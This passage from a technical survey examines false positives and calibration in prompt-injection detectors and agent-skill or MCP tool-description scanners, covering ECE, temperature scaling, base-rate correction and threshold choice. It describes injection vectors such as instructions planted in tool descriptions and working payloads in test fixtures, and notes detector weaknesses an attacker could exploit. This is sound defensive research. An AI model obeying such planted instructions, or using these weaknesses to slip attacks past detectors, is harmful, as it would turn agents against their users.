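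For some scanners, a stricter threshold wouldn't help. OSS-Detect-Backdoor raised an average of 11.7 alerts on each benign skill and 6.3 on each malicious one, and the YARA rules raised an average of 106 and 60. On the skills that Truong-Le and colleagues used to choose thresholds, the alert counts had AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.47, about the same as guessing. Legitimate skills download packages, read keys and contact outside services, and these actions trigger the rules.

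Adding a language model did not reliably prevent false positives. Cisco's scanner flagged seven more benign skills with an eight-billion-parameter model than without one. Truong-Le and colleagues' own system used a much larger model but still flagged 21 of the 60 benign skills when given only their contents. When it also had a record of what each skill did in a sandbox, it flagged five, and recall rose from 68% to 79%. The skills' text alone apparently didn't contain enough information for the model to judge them.

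### Rules behind the false alarms

SkillGate first searches each file for 530 patterns, then sends the text around any match to a language model. The patterns matched 540 of the 1,650 files, at least 390 of them benign. The language model cleared nearly all of the benign files, leaving about 17 false positives. The most common cause was base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as plain characters. Attackers use it to hide commands, but it also appears in harmless documentation examples.

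Another common cause is a skill that reads its own API key to call the service the key belongs to. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a skill library in which a scanner reported critical findings in 11 skills. Eight of these name a credential in their own header, and the library's maintainers had already documented this use of keys as a systematic false positive. The maintainers have an interest in clearing their own work, but they accepted one finding from a similar rule as genuine and fixed the problem.

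A rule can also flag a skill for doing what it was designed to do. *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) examined 954 popular skills, of which Snyk's scanner had flagged 326. One rule, which warns that a skill takes in third-party content, flagged 263 of these and was the only warning for 169. It applies even when reading web pages is the skill's whole purpose. Nobody had labelled these skills, so the figures don't give a false positive rate. The warning is true in the sense that reading web pages exposes the agent to injections, but it doesn't help a user tell a bad skill from a good one.

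Mecca and colleagues also found that the label "benign" can be doubtful. Their scanner flagged 45 of 130 skills that SkillTrustBench classes as normal, with 87 findings in total. Three reviewers judged each finding and confirmed 74 as real weaknesses by majority vote, although none appeared malicious. The scanner's FPR is 35% if "benign" means without hostile intent, but at most 10% if it means without a security weakness, because the 13 unconfirmed findings can involve no more than 13 skills. The reviewers started from the scanner's explanations, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

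### Tool descriptions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. An MCP server sends the agent a list of its tools and their descriptions, and an attacker who controls the server can put instructions in the descriptions. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, ran Cisco's mcp-scanner on tool lists from 1,871 recorded agent sessions. Using pattern rules alone, the scanner had a recall of 15.9% and an FPR of 16.3%, so it flagged successful attacks slightly less often than everything else.

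This result is weaker evidence against the scanner than it appears. In 52 of the 82 malicious server versions, the attackers did not change the tool list, so no scanner of descriptions could detect those attacks. The 1,140 negative sessions include some with a poisoned tool whose attack never took effect, so some of the "false positives" may be correct detections of injected text. The sessions also reuse a small number of servers, so one badly worded description could produce many of the errors. The 16.3% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the scanner flags benign descriptions.

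In another configuration, which compares each tool's description with its code, mcp-scanner raised only two reports on 100 servers. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) classifies both as false positives, one caused by ordinary use of an API key. As in the GitHub census, false alarms were rare, but the alerts were still wrong.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited each decision made by their own system in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. The system combines pattern rules with a score for similarity to known examples, and can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. On 1,521 benign texts, its false-positive rate was 11.7% if referrals count as flags and 1.5% if only blocks do. The 1.5% rate is hardly a success, because the system referred 68.5% of all texts, benign and malicious, to a person.

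The full system flagged 143 benign texts that a separate rule engine had passed. The middle half of their similarity scores lay between 0.454 and 0.524, and Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş conclude that no threshold on this score could remove these false positives without losing a comparable number of detections. But the system bases its decisions on a combined score that it doesn't record, so the conclusion may not hold for that score.

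They then read eight of the 143, chosen at random. Four were everyday requests, such as how to repair a cracked pipe. One text labeled "benign" was a request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls and ended with an adversarial suffix, so flagging it was correct. Another was a request for sexually explicit fiction, which the corpus has no category for. Eight texts are too few to estimate how many labels are wrong, but one clear mistake is a reason to check the rest.

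The system blocked 23 benign texts outright, all because of a component meant to catch secrets in a tool's response. The system ran it on the first 100 characters of the input instead. Twenty of the texts contained a word such as "password" or "token", and the other three contained fragments of code.

The corpus represents real tool descriptions poorly. Only 133 of its benign texts came from an index of MCP servers, and about half of all its benign texts are copies of others, wrapped in an imitation tool call. This wrapper lowered the FPR on the same texts from 21.2% to 3.2%, whereas placing text in JSON raised it in Shire and Kim's test. All the benign copies share one neutral wrapper, while the malicious ones have wrappers that contain attack phrases. The wrapper alone is therefore enough to identify the label, which probably explains the lower FPR.

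### A fair test for fixtures and payload lists

The evidence on test fixtures is indirect. The GitHub census shows that they trigger keyword searches but gives no rate. Corll's rates for security documents combine CTF writeups with whitepapers and red-team material.

A fair test set would take real files from many repositories and report a separate false positive rate for each kind: plain functions, comments, stored prompts, fixtures, payload lists, CTF writeups, skills and tool descriptions. Generated files are too easy a test. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that its scanner flagged none of 270 generated benign skills, but notes that skills from real installations would be a harder test. By the rule of three, supporting a false positive rate below 1% takes about 300 files of each kind with no false positives, and more if many come from the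 same project.

The set should also include injected versions of the same files, in the same format, so that a detector can't use format to recognise attacks. These would reveal any large drop in recall like DistilBERT's. Each detector should receive the same kind of input as it would in use, whether that is a whole file with its path or a single string.

A fixture that holds a working payload is the hardest item to label. Its developer is mentioning the attack, not using it, so the fixture is benign. But a coding agent that opens the file might still obey the payload. One label can't express both facts, so annotators should record three things:

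- whether the text contains a complete injection
- who put it there and for what purpose
- whether a specified model obeys it when it opens the file during an ordinary task

Like the census reviewers, annotators need access to the repository to determine a fixture's purpose, and they should look for test code that loads it. Truong-Le and colleagues' scanner also uses context, and doesn't treat attack terms in fixtures or defensive documentation as direct evidence of malice.

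The labels given to test fixtures can change the reported false positive rate considerably. Suppose a set has 1,000 benign files, 100 of which are fixtures with working payloads, and a detector flags 80 of the fixtures and 9 of the other files. Its false positive rate is 8.9% with the fixtures and 1.0% without them. Counting the fixtures as attacks would improve a detector's score for flagging every quotation, and leaving them out would hide the errors that matter most to developers of security tools. It is better to count them as benign but report their rate separately. Fixtures that the model obeyed should also be reported separately, because blocking one of those prevents a real failure even though nobody intended an attack.

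## What a detector's score means on unfamiliar text

An operator can read a detector's score as a probability only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match the actual frequency of injections. Someone who blocks a file that scores 0.99 but asks a person to check one that scores 0.6 is relying on that calibration. A detector that is well calibrated on chat prompts can still be badly calibrated on security articles. Improving its calibration also doesn't necessarily reduce its false positives.

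### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort texts into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of its texts that are injections. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of texts in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{p}_b - a_b \rvert.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of texts in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of texts, $\bar{p}_b$ is the bin's average score and $a_b$ is the fraction of its texts that are injections. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 texts and three bins.

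| Scores in bin | Texts | Average score | Injections | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 800 | 0.05 | 16 (2%) | 0.03 | 0.0240 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 50 | 0.50 | 20 (40%) | 0.10 | 0.0050 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 150 | 0.95 | 120 (80%) | 0.15 | 0.0225 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.0515. Many papers use a variant of ECE that compares the detector's confidence in its chosen label with the share of labels that are correct. In this variant, a score of 0.05 counts as 95% confidence that the text is benign.

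A low ECE doesn't make a detector useful. In the example, 156 of the 1,000 texts are injections, so a detector that gave every text a score of 0.156 would have an ECE of zero without telling any of them apart. The Brier score penalises this. It is the average squared distance between the score and the truth, where $y_i$ is 1 for an injection and 0 for a benign text:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

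The constant detector would have a Brier score of 0.13, while a perfect detector would have 0. Confident mistakes raise the Brier score the most. A benign text that scores 0.95 adds 0.90 to the sum of squared errors, and one that scores 0.5 adds 0.25.

Temperature scaling is a common way to improve calibration after training. It divides the gap between the two logits by a constant $T$:

$$p_T = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{inj}}-z_{\text{ben}})/T}}.$$

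A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. With $T=2$, a gap of 7 gives a score of 0.97 instead of 0.999. Developers choose the temperature that best fits a labelled validation set.

### Calibration on different datasets

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine general safety classifiers on 12 datasets and found that they tended to be overconfident. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%, but its ECE ranged from 4.4% on one dataset to 33.8% on another.

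Temperature scaling did not reliably improve calibration. Liu and colleagues fitted each model's temperature on XSTest, a small set of safe and unsafe prompts, and used it on all the other datasets. Llama Guard's average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts fell from 28.5% to 26.3%, but nearly three quarters of this improvement came from XSTest. The average ECE for MD-Judge, which classifies chatbot responses, rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

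Contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data, measures a model's bias toward one label on blank input, then adjusts the scores to cancel it. In the same study, this lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of six models but raised WildGuard's to 24.1%.

Newer guard models vary just as much. Lek and colleagues measured ECE for 13 of them in 2026. NemoGuard's was 3.5% on a set of chatbot responses and 30.5% on PHTest, the harmless prompts that look harmful. Llama Guard 3 showed the opposite pattern, with 7.5% on PHTest and 26.6% on BeaverTails, another set of responses. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average, 8.8%, but still ranged from 1.9% to 16.0% across datasets. A model's average ECE is therefore a poor guide to its calibration on any one kind of text.

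Training can improve calibration too. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training for robustness to changes in wording cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35–40% on BeaverTails. *UniGuard* (2026) added a calibration term to a small guard model's training objective. The model then decided 73–78% of cases on three unfamiliar benchmarks and deferred the rest for review, compared with a much smaller share decided without the term. These are general safety guards, so the figures may not apply to injection detectors.

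### When attacks are rare

Even on familiar text, a detector's scores are too high if attacks were more common in its training data than they are in use. Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. If $\pi$ is the base rate, the log-odds that a text $x$ is an injection are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{P(x \mid \text{injection})}{P(x \mid \text{benign})} + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The first term on the right is the evidence in the text, and the second depends only on the base rate. If half of the training texts were attacks, the second term was ln 1, or zero, in training. If one in 1,000 texts the detector sees in use is an attack, the second term should be ln(1/999), or about −6.9. The operator therefore needs to subtract 6.9 from the log-odds of every score.

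A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. The correction divides these by 999, giving odds of 99 to 999, or a probability of about 9%. A score of 0.999 becomes a probability of 50% after the same correction. Attacks made up 53% of the training data in PIDS-Bench, so the correction for its detectors would be slightly larger, at 7.0 in natural log-odds, and a score of 0.99 would mean a probability of about 8%.

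LLaDA-Guard compares the labels "safe" and "unsafe", and Lek and colleagues convert that comparison into a probability by explicitly assuming that the two are equally common. An operator with a better estimate of the base rate could use that instead.

The correction subtracts the same amount from every text's log-odds, so it doesn't change how the texts rank or the AUROC. It changes what the detector flags only if the operator keeps the threshold at 0.5, which then corresponds to a threshold of 0.999 on the raw scores.

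A detector's precision also falls when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim calculated this for their DeBERTa detector using its error rates on ordinary text. If 10% of texts are attacks, 89% of the detector's flags are correct. The figure falls to 43% when 1% are attacks and to 7% when 0.1% are.

The correction is valid only if attacks and benign texts each look the same as they did in training, with only their proportions changed. Security writing doesn't meet this condition. In the training run that Shire and Kim examined, 32.1% of their benign security texts scored 0.9 or higher. Even if every attack in security writing also scored that high, such scores would be only about 3.1 times (1/0.321) as common among attacks as among benign texts. At a base rate of one attack in 1,000 texts, no more than about 0.3% of the security texts scoring 0.9 or higher would be attacks. An operator who corrected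 only for the base rate would greatly overestimate the risk from these texts.

### Temperature scaling on security writing

Shire and Kim tested whether temperature scaling would reduce false positives on their 1,472 benign security texts. The best temperatures were 2.02 for the DeBERTa detector and 1.82 for DistilBERT, so both detectors were overconfident.

| Detector | Measure | Before scaling | After scaling |
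|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | ECE | 0.0114 | 0.0052 |
| DeBERTa | Brier score | 0.0116 | 0.0108 |
| DeBERTa | FPR on security texts | 38.25% | 38.25% |
| DistilBERT | ECE | 0.0114 | 0.0049 |
| DistilBERT | Brier score | 0.0153 | 0.0148 |
| DistilBERT | FPR on security texts | 47.02% | 47.02% |

Temperature scaling roughly halved ECE but did not change the false-positive rates. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags a text when its injection logit is larger than its benign logit, and dividing both logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger. The rates would have stayed the same for any detector and any temperature, so the lack of change doesn't help explain why the detectors flag security writing.

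The high scores of benign texts are stronger evidence, because no order-preserving rescaling can move a benign text below an attack that it outranks. Shire and Kim argue that no such rescaling could bring scores above 0.9 back across the boundary. This isn't quite right, since the base-rate correction lowers the score of a benign text from 0.99 to 0.09, but it also lowers the score of every attack that ranked below that text. Even when Shire and Kim chose the DeBERTa detector's threshold using the labels of the security texts, the lowest FPR they could get on these texts while catching at least half of the attacks was 15.5%.

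*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that several injection detectors with a high AUROC performed poorly at strict false-positive limits, and left open whether temperature scaling would help. Scaling can't improve recall at a given false-positive rate if the operator chooses a new threshold afterward, because that recall depends only on the order of the scores, which scaling preserves.

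The same limit appears in research outside AI safety. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) studied a gate that decides when a simple model can safely replace a more complex one. In one setting, recalibration cut the gate's expected calibration error from 0.184 to 0.060, but the share of cases the gate could safely pass to the simple model fell slightly. The paper concludes that a large improvement would require a gate that ranks cases better.

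The ECE and Brier scores in the table describe ordinary text and would be much worse on security writing. In the run where 32.1% of benign security texts scored 0.9 or higher, those texts alone would make the Brier score at least 0.321 × 0.9², or 0.26. ECE would be at least 0.20 under either definition, and a developer who saw only the published ECE of about 0.01 would not know this.

Having a person review uncertain cases wouldn't help much either. In the same run, 62.8% of the security texts scored 0.1 or lower, and only about 5% scored between 0.1 and 0.9. Reviewing those and blocking everything above 0.9 would still block nearly a third of the benign texts.

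### How a pooled average hides confident errors

Testing on a mixture of security writing and ordinary text may not reveal the problem, because ECE averages over all texts. Biswas proved a limit on how much confident misses can contribute to it. If a test set has $N$ texts and the detector gives $m$ attacks a score near zero, those attacks add at most

$$\frac{m}{N}$$

to the pooled ECE. Each text has a weight of $1/N$ in the average, and the gap between a score and the truth can't exceed 1. For example, ten confident misses among 10,000 texts add at most 0.001, even if they are the only ten attacks in the set.

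Biswas found a clear case of this with the larger Prompt Guard 2 model. The test set had 60 documents with injected scams or misinformation and 778 clean ones. The pooled ECE was 0.062, but the ECE on the attacks alone was 0.907. Attacks made up only 7% of the set, so their error could add only about 0.065 to the average.

An error of 0.907 on attacks is the average distance between the attacks' scores and 1, so it doesn't prove miscalibration by itself. A detector that gave every document in this set 0.07 would be perfectly calibrated, but its error on the attacks would be 0.93. The 0.907 error does show that the model gave most of the attacks very low scores, which matters to an operator who treats a low score as evidence of safety.

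The same limit applies to false alarms, since pooled ECE treats a confident false alarm like an equally confident miss. Suppose a company screens 100,000 texts, including 300 security articles, and the detector gives 100 of those articles a score near 1 even though they are harmless. These false alarms add at most 0.001 to the ECE, but the company loses access to a third of its security articles.

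As benign traffic grows, a fixed number of missed attacks has less effect on the average. The effect of false alarms doesn't shrink if the traffic keeps the same mix, because their number grows with it. They are hard to notice in the average only when the affected kind of text is a small part of the total. If security writing made up half the traffic, a 31% false-positive rate on it would be easy to notice.

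High average scores on benign text are better evidence of miscalibration than low scores on attacks. A calibrated detector's average score equals the share of texts that are attacks. If one text in 1,000 is an attack, the average should be 0.001, but the average on the benign security texts was at least 0.29.

### An offset or a lost ranking

A change in the kind of text can cause an offset, in which a detector's scores move up or down together but keep their order. It can also cause a ranking failure, either alone or with an offset. A new threshold can repair only the offset.

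Biswas found what looks like an offset in the scores of a seven-billion-parameter language-model judge. The judge's threshold was set to flag 1% of benign chat-style prompts, and it was then tested on documents with injected instructions to change the form of the model's output, such as by translating it. The judge missed 80.5% of these injections, although its AUROC was 0.909. It also flagged only 0.1% of the clean documents, rather than the intended 1%. The threshold was evidently too high for this kind of text, and a lower one would catch more injections.

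It is less clear how many more attacks the judge would catch at a new threshold, because Biswas doesn't report its recall there. The number can't be worked out from AUROC alone. A detector with an AUROC of 0.909 could catch no attacks until it flagged 9.1% of benign texts, and then catch every attack.

Tehabsim and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern in a jailbreak detector. For one family of attacks, its AUROC was 0.942, but it caught only 11.4% of those attacks while flagging 5.4% of benign prompts. At a false-positive rate of 7.6%, it caught them all. Changing the threshold fixes such a detector only if the operator can tolerate the extra false alarms.

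On the same documents that Biswas gave the judge, version 2 of ProtectAI's detector ranked injections against clean documents slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.424. To flag only 1% of the clean documents, Biswas had to raise its threshold to 1.000, at which it missed 99.3% of the injections. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model's results on the scam and misinformation documents fell between those of the judge and ProtectAI's detector. A new threshold brought its FPR down from 14.5% to 1%, but the share of missed attacks rose from 22% to 68%.

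Scores can also fail to rank texts when nearly all of them fall at the ends of the scale. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared two guards for harmful content. One predicted a label directly, and rescaling its scores with a single temperature cut its expected calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. The other reasoned before answering, and 99.8% of its scores were 0 or 1. Rescaling can't separate texts with identical scores, and at a false-positive rate of 1%, this guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

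A detector's FPR at the default threshold can fall sharply while its ranking of attacks above benign text barely improves. In Liu's test, removing YAML keys from AgentDojo's tool output cut PIGuard's FPR by two thirds but raised its recall at a 1% FPR by less than one percentage point. Many benign scores dropped below 0.5, but too few of the highest benign scores dropped below the attacks' scores to raise recall much.

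### Calibrating each kind of text separately

One correction for all texts can't fix errors that differ between kinds of text. In the three-bin example, the top bin has 150 texts with an average score of 0.95, and 120 of them are injections. Suppose 100 of these texts are chat prompts, 98 of them injections, and 50 are security articles, 22 of them injections. Lowering the bin's average score to 0.80 would bring its gap to zero, but the scores would be too low for the chat prompts, 98% of which are injections, and too high for the articles, 44% of which are.

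A stricter standard requires calibration within each kind of text. For every kind $g$ and score $p$,

$$P(\text{injection} \mid \text{score} = p,\ \text{kind} = g) = p.$$

An operator could fit a separate correction for each kind of text. In the example, chat prompts in the top bin would get a score of 0.98 and security articles 0.44. Articles would then rank below chat prompts that originally had the same score. Separate corrections can therefore improve the overall ranking, which temperature scaling with a single constant can't do. But they can't separate the 22 injected articles from the 28 harmless ones if all 50 started with the same score.

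A separate correction for security writing would help if injected security articles scored even higher than harmless ones, because the problem would then be partly an offset. It would not help if the two kinds of article scored alike. PIDS-Bench can't show which is the case because its security set contains only benign texts.

Nobody seems to have published a test of separate calibration for injection detectors. Shire and Kim list separate thresholds by source or format as untested. They also haven't compared temperature scaling with more flexible methods such as isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve to the scores. They point out that a single rising curve would not change which combinations of recall and FPR are achievable.

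The main practical difficulty is getting enough labelled attacks. If one security article in 1,000 contains an injection, an operator would have to label about 100,000 articles to find 100 attacks. It would take less work to collect injected and harmless articles separately, fit the correction on a balanced sample, and then adjust for the base rate. The base rate should be specific to the kind of text, since emails from strangers probably contain more attacks than a company's own files.

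The detector also needs a reliable way to identify the kind of text it receives. Shire and Kim warn that if this depends on formatting an attacker controls, the attacker may be able to choose the more lenient treatment. The application can avoid this by assigning the kind based on which tool returned the text. Even then, a label such as "security article" would be risky for a web page, because anyone can publish a page that looks like one.

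## Choosing a threshold and carrying it to new text

A detector's makers publish one model, but each operator must choose the score at which the application blocks a text. That threshold can fall almost anywhere, depending on the rule used to choose it. These are five published or default thresholds for the second version of ProtectAI's detector. The best-F1 threshold comes from Shire and Kim, and the three for a 1% false-positive rate (FPR) come from Biswas.

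| Rule | Text used to choose the threshold | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Default | None | 0.5 |
| Best F1 | PIDS-Bench validation set | 0.002 |
| 1% FPR | Benign chat-style prompts | 0.028 |
| 1% FPR | Benign prompts from a jailbreak collection | 0.053 |
| 1% FPR | Benign emails and tables | 1.000 |

A text that scores 0.1 passes under two of these thresholds and gets blocked under the other three.

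### Four rules

The default of 0.5 requires no data, which is probably why it is so common.

The best-F1 rule uses a labelled validation set. The developer tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the highest F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of injections caught, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of injections missed. The result depends on how common attacks are in the validation set. Injections made up about half of Shire and Kim's, and their DeBERTa detector reached an F1 of 0.988 on a similar test set. In traffic with one attack per 1,000 texts, its F1 would be about 0.13.

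The quantile rule fixes the FPR directly. Tehabsim and colleagues write it as

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big),$$

where $C$ is a set of benign texts, $s(x)$ is a text's score and $\alpha$ is the target FPR. For a target of 1%, an operator can score 1,000 benign texts and put the threshold just above the eleventh-highest score, so that the detector flags ten of them. This rule requires no examples of attacks, but it also guarantees nothing about recall.

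The cost rule starts from the harm that each error does. Suppose a false alarm costs $C_{FP}$, a missed attack costs $C_{FN}$, and a text has probability $p$ of being an injection. Blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and passing it has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Blocking is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

This requires a calibrated probability. The last column below applies the base-rate correction for a detector that is well calibrated on a training set of half attacks and half benign texts, but is used where one text in 1,000 is an attack.

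| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Threshold on the calibrated probability | Threshold on the raw score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.500 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.091 |

With attacks this rare, an operator who keeps the default threshold of 0.5 in effect treats a miss as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio might be reasonable for an agent that can send money, but it seems far too high for a tool that summarises articles. The last column also applies only if benign text looks as it did in training, so it can't be relied on for security writing.

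### Very different thresholds with the same F1

Shire and Kim searched thresholds in steps of 0.002 for the one with the best F1. The DeBERTa detector's five training runs gave thresholds of 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. DistilBERT's thresholds ranged from 0.112 to 0.664. The word-frequency model gave 0.518 every time.

A well-calibrated detector with an F1 of 0.988 would have a best threshold near 0.49. F1 is twice the number of injections caught, divided by the number of flagged texts plus the number of injections. Flagging one more text that has probability $p$ of being an injection adds 1 to the denominator and an average of $2p$ to the numerator, so F1 rises only if $p$ is more than half the current F1. The word-frequency model's best threshold is close to 0.49.

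The thresholds chosen for the DeBERTa runs could be far from 0.5 because few texts score in the middle of the scale. The validation set had about 2,000 injections, so one extra error changes F1 by about 0.0002, and a single text can decide which threshold is chosen. The choice made little difference to the test results. F1 barely varied between runs, and the average false positive rate on the public security texts was 32.8% with the chosen thresholds, compared with 31.4% at 0.5.

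On other kinds of text, many benign files could score between 0.01 and 0.904. These two thresholds would then give very different FPRs, and the validation set provides almost no reason to prefer either.

The best-F1 rule can also add far more false alarms than detections. For ProtectAI's detector, it lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.002, which raised recall on ordinary injections from 86% to 91% but raised the FPR on all 1,472 security texts from 21.6% to 32.2%. If one security text in 1,000 contained an attack, and the detector caught those attacks as often as ordinary ones, the lower threshold would cause about 1,900 extra false alarms for every extra attack caught. The validation set's benign texts were mostly ordinary chatbot requests, so the extra false alarms on security texts hardly affected F1.

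### Searching every threshold

Shire and Kim swept the threshold from 0 to 1 for each training run of all three detectors. No threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 on ordinary text and a false positive rate of at most 10% on the 872 public security texts.

| Detector | FPR on public security texts at the best-F1 threshold | Lowest FPR with F1 of at least 0.95 | Range of the lowest FPR across runs |
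|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 32.8% | 22.6% | 15.0–31.1% |
| Word-frequency model | 45.1% | 24.1% | Same in every run |
| DistilBERT | 47.1% | 27.7% | 12.3–38.8% |

Shire and Kim found the lowest rates by looking at the test results, so an operator who had to choose a threshold in advance would probably do worse.

The sweep doesn't show that every threshold fails. An F1 of 0.95 requires a recall of about 90% even with no false alarms, so an operator willing to miss more attacks could go below 22.6%, though it is unclear how far. Shire and Kim give 15.5% for a threshold that still catches at least half of attacks, but they also say that the detector met a 10% target under the same conditions. These statements can't both be true, so neither figure is safe to use.

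### Freezing a threshold and changing the text

The quantile rule works well if future benign text resembles the text used to set the threshold. Biswas's results on documents show how thresholds that flagged 1% of 399 benign chat-style prompts perform, without adjustment, on a different kind of text. The table compares these results with those on two other benign collections. Biswas doesn't report the judge's threshold.

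| Detector | Threshold | Recall, direct injections | FPR, emails and tables | FPR, prompts from a jailbreak collection | FPR, NotInject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.028 | 45% | 39.7% | 1.3% | 46.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.004 | 47% | 14.5% | 16.6% | 19.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.021 | 16% | 2.7% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Language-model judge | Not given | 69% | 0.1% | 8.8% | 2.9% |

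Chance can't explain most of these increases. Four of the 399 prompts scored above each threshold, so the true FPR on prompts of that kind could be between about 0.4% and 2.6%, but not 15% or 40%.

ProtectAI's threshold carried over almost perfectly to benign prompts from the jailbreak collection but failed on documents, while the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model's threshold did the opposite. An operator therefore can't use one detector's results to predict which kinds of text another detector's threshold will carry over to.

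Choosing the threshold on harder benign text prevents these false alarms but can eliminate most of the detector's recall. Biswas repeated the experiment with thresholds set on each of the four benign collections.

| Benign text used to set a 1% FPR | ProtectAI v2: recall on direct injections | Prompt Guard 2, larger: recall on scams and misinformation in documents |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-style prompts | 45% | 78% |
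| Prompts from a jailbreak collection | 44% | 15% |
| Emails and tables | 18% | 32% |
| NotInject | 5% | 0% |

With a threshold strict enough for NotInject, these detectors catch almost no attacks. The second column of recall figures is imprecise because it is based on only 60 document attacks. Truncation may also have affected it. Biswas says no input exceeded the limit, but the reported median length of 19 tokens seems too short for an email with an added instruction.

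Other kinds of guard show the same problem. Tehabsim and colleagues set their 5% threshold on only 200 curated prompts, but sampling error doesn't explain the 12–27% they found on real users' prompts, since it could put the true rate no higher than about 9%. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested text-similarity guardrails for agents, using a threshold that flagged none of 192 legitimate replies. When the request templates and source formats changed, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 replies from one language model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from another (35.9%). The stricter threshold had also reduced the number of real problems caught for the first model from 11 of 19 to one, so an operator would have lost recall without getting the expected FPR.

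### Prompt Guard 2 at two thresholds

The larger Prompt Guard 2 model did well in some studies and poorly in others, and the threshold probably explains much of the difference. The model flagged less than 1% of Liu's ordinary text and tool output at the default threshold of 0.5, but 14.5% of benign documents at Biswas's threshold of 0.004.

A score of 0.004 corresponds to odds of 249 to 1 against an injection, so Biswas's threshold blocks texts that the model rates as almost certainly benign. The threshold had to be that low to flag even 1% of the chat-style prompts, because nearly all of them scored close to zero.

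The two studies used different texts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold. The comparison is closer on NotInject, where Mozilla.ai's FPR of 3.2%, probably at the default threshold, is about a sixth of Biswas's 19.2%.

At the default threshold of 0.5, the model missed most of the ordinary injections in PIDS-Bench but still flagged 15% of the benign security texts. A threshold that produces few false positives on READMEs may therefore produce more on articles about attacks.

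### From a rate to a count of false alarms

An FPR becomes easier to judge once it is a count. Precision depends on the base rate $\pi$ and recall $R$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector has a recall of roughly 99% and an FPR of roughly 1.24% on ordinary text. At those rates, a detector run on a million texts, of which 1,000 are attacks, would catch 990 attacks and raise 12,388 false alarms, so 7.4% of its flags would be correct. Its FPR would have to be about 0.1% for half of its flags to be correct, and about 0.01% for 90% to be correct.

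Now suppose that 10% of the benign texts are security writing, which the detector flags 31.4% of the time. The overall FPR is

$$0.9 \times 1.24\% + 0.1 \times 31.4\% \approx 4.3\%.$$

About three quarters of the false alarms come from that tenth of the traffic, and precision drops to 2.3%. An operator who monitors only the overall false positive rate can miss that the errors are concentrated in one type of text. On the same mix of traffic, an overall rate of 1% could mean that the detector wrongly flags 10% of security writing and nothing else.

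Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how the mix of benign sessions affects precision. Their detectors score the record of a whole agent session, including its tool calls, instead of a single text. With attacks in 2% of sessions, one detector had an AUROC of 0.879 but a precision of 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each attack it caught. Its precision would be 11.7% if all the other sessions were plainly benign and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. Because the mix alone can change precision threefold, a precision figure means little without a description of the benign data.

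A detector that splits a long file into $N$ windows has more chances to flag it wrongly, so the calculation for blocked tasks also applies here. If errors are independent and each window has an FPR of $p$, the file's FPR is $1-(1-p)^N$. A 20,000-token file makes about 40 windows of 512 tokens.

| Windows in the file | File FPR if $p$ is 0.1% | File FPR if $p$ is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
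| 40 | 3.9% | 33% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% |

Windows from the same file aren't independent, because they share an author, a subject, a format and sometimes text. Sheltron's model card specifies windows of 1,024 tokens that start 768 tokens apart, so each repeats a quarter of the one before. For files of $N$ windows and a window FPR of $p$, the file FPR could be as low as $p$ if every false alarm fell in the same few files, and it can't exceed $Np$. With 40 windows and a window FPR of 1%, the file FPR is therefore between 1% and 40%.

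Operators can avoid this uncertainty by applying the quantile rule to whole files. They take the highest window score in each benign file and set the threshold from those scores, so the measured FPR reflects any clustering. The sample needs the same range of lengths as the files in use, because a threshold set on short READMEs will flag too many long manuals.

### Resetting a threshold without labels

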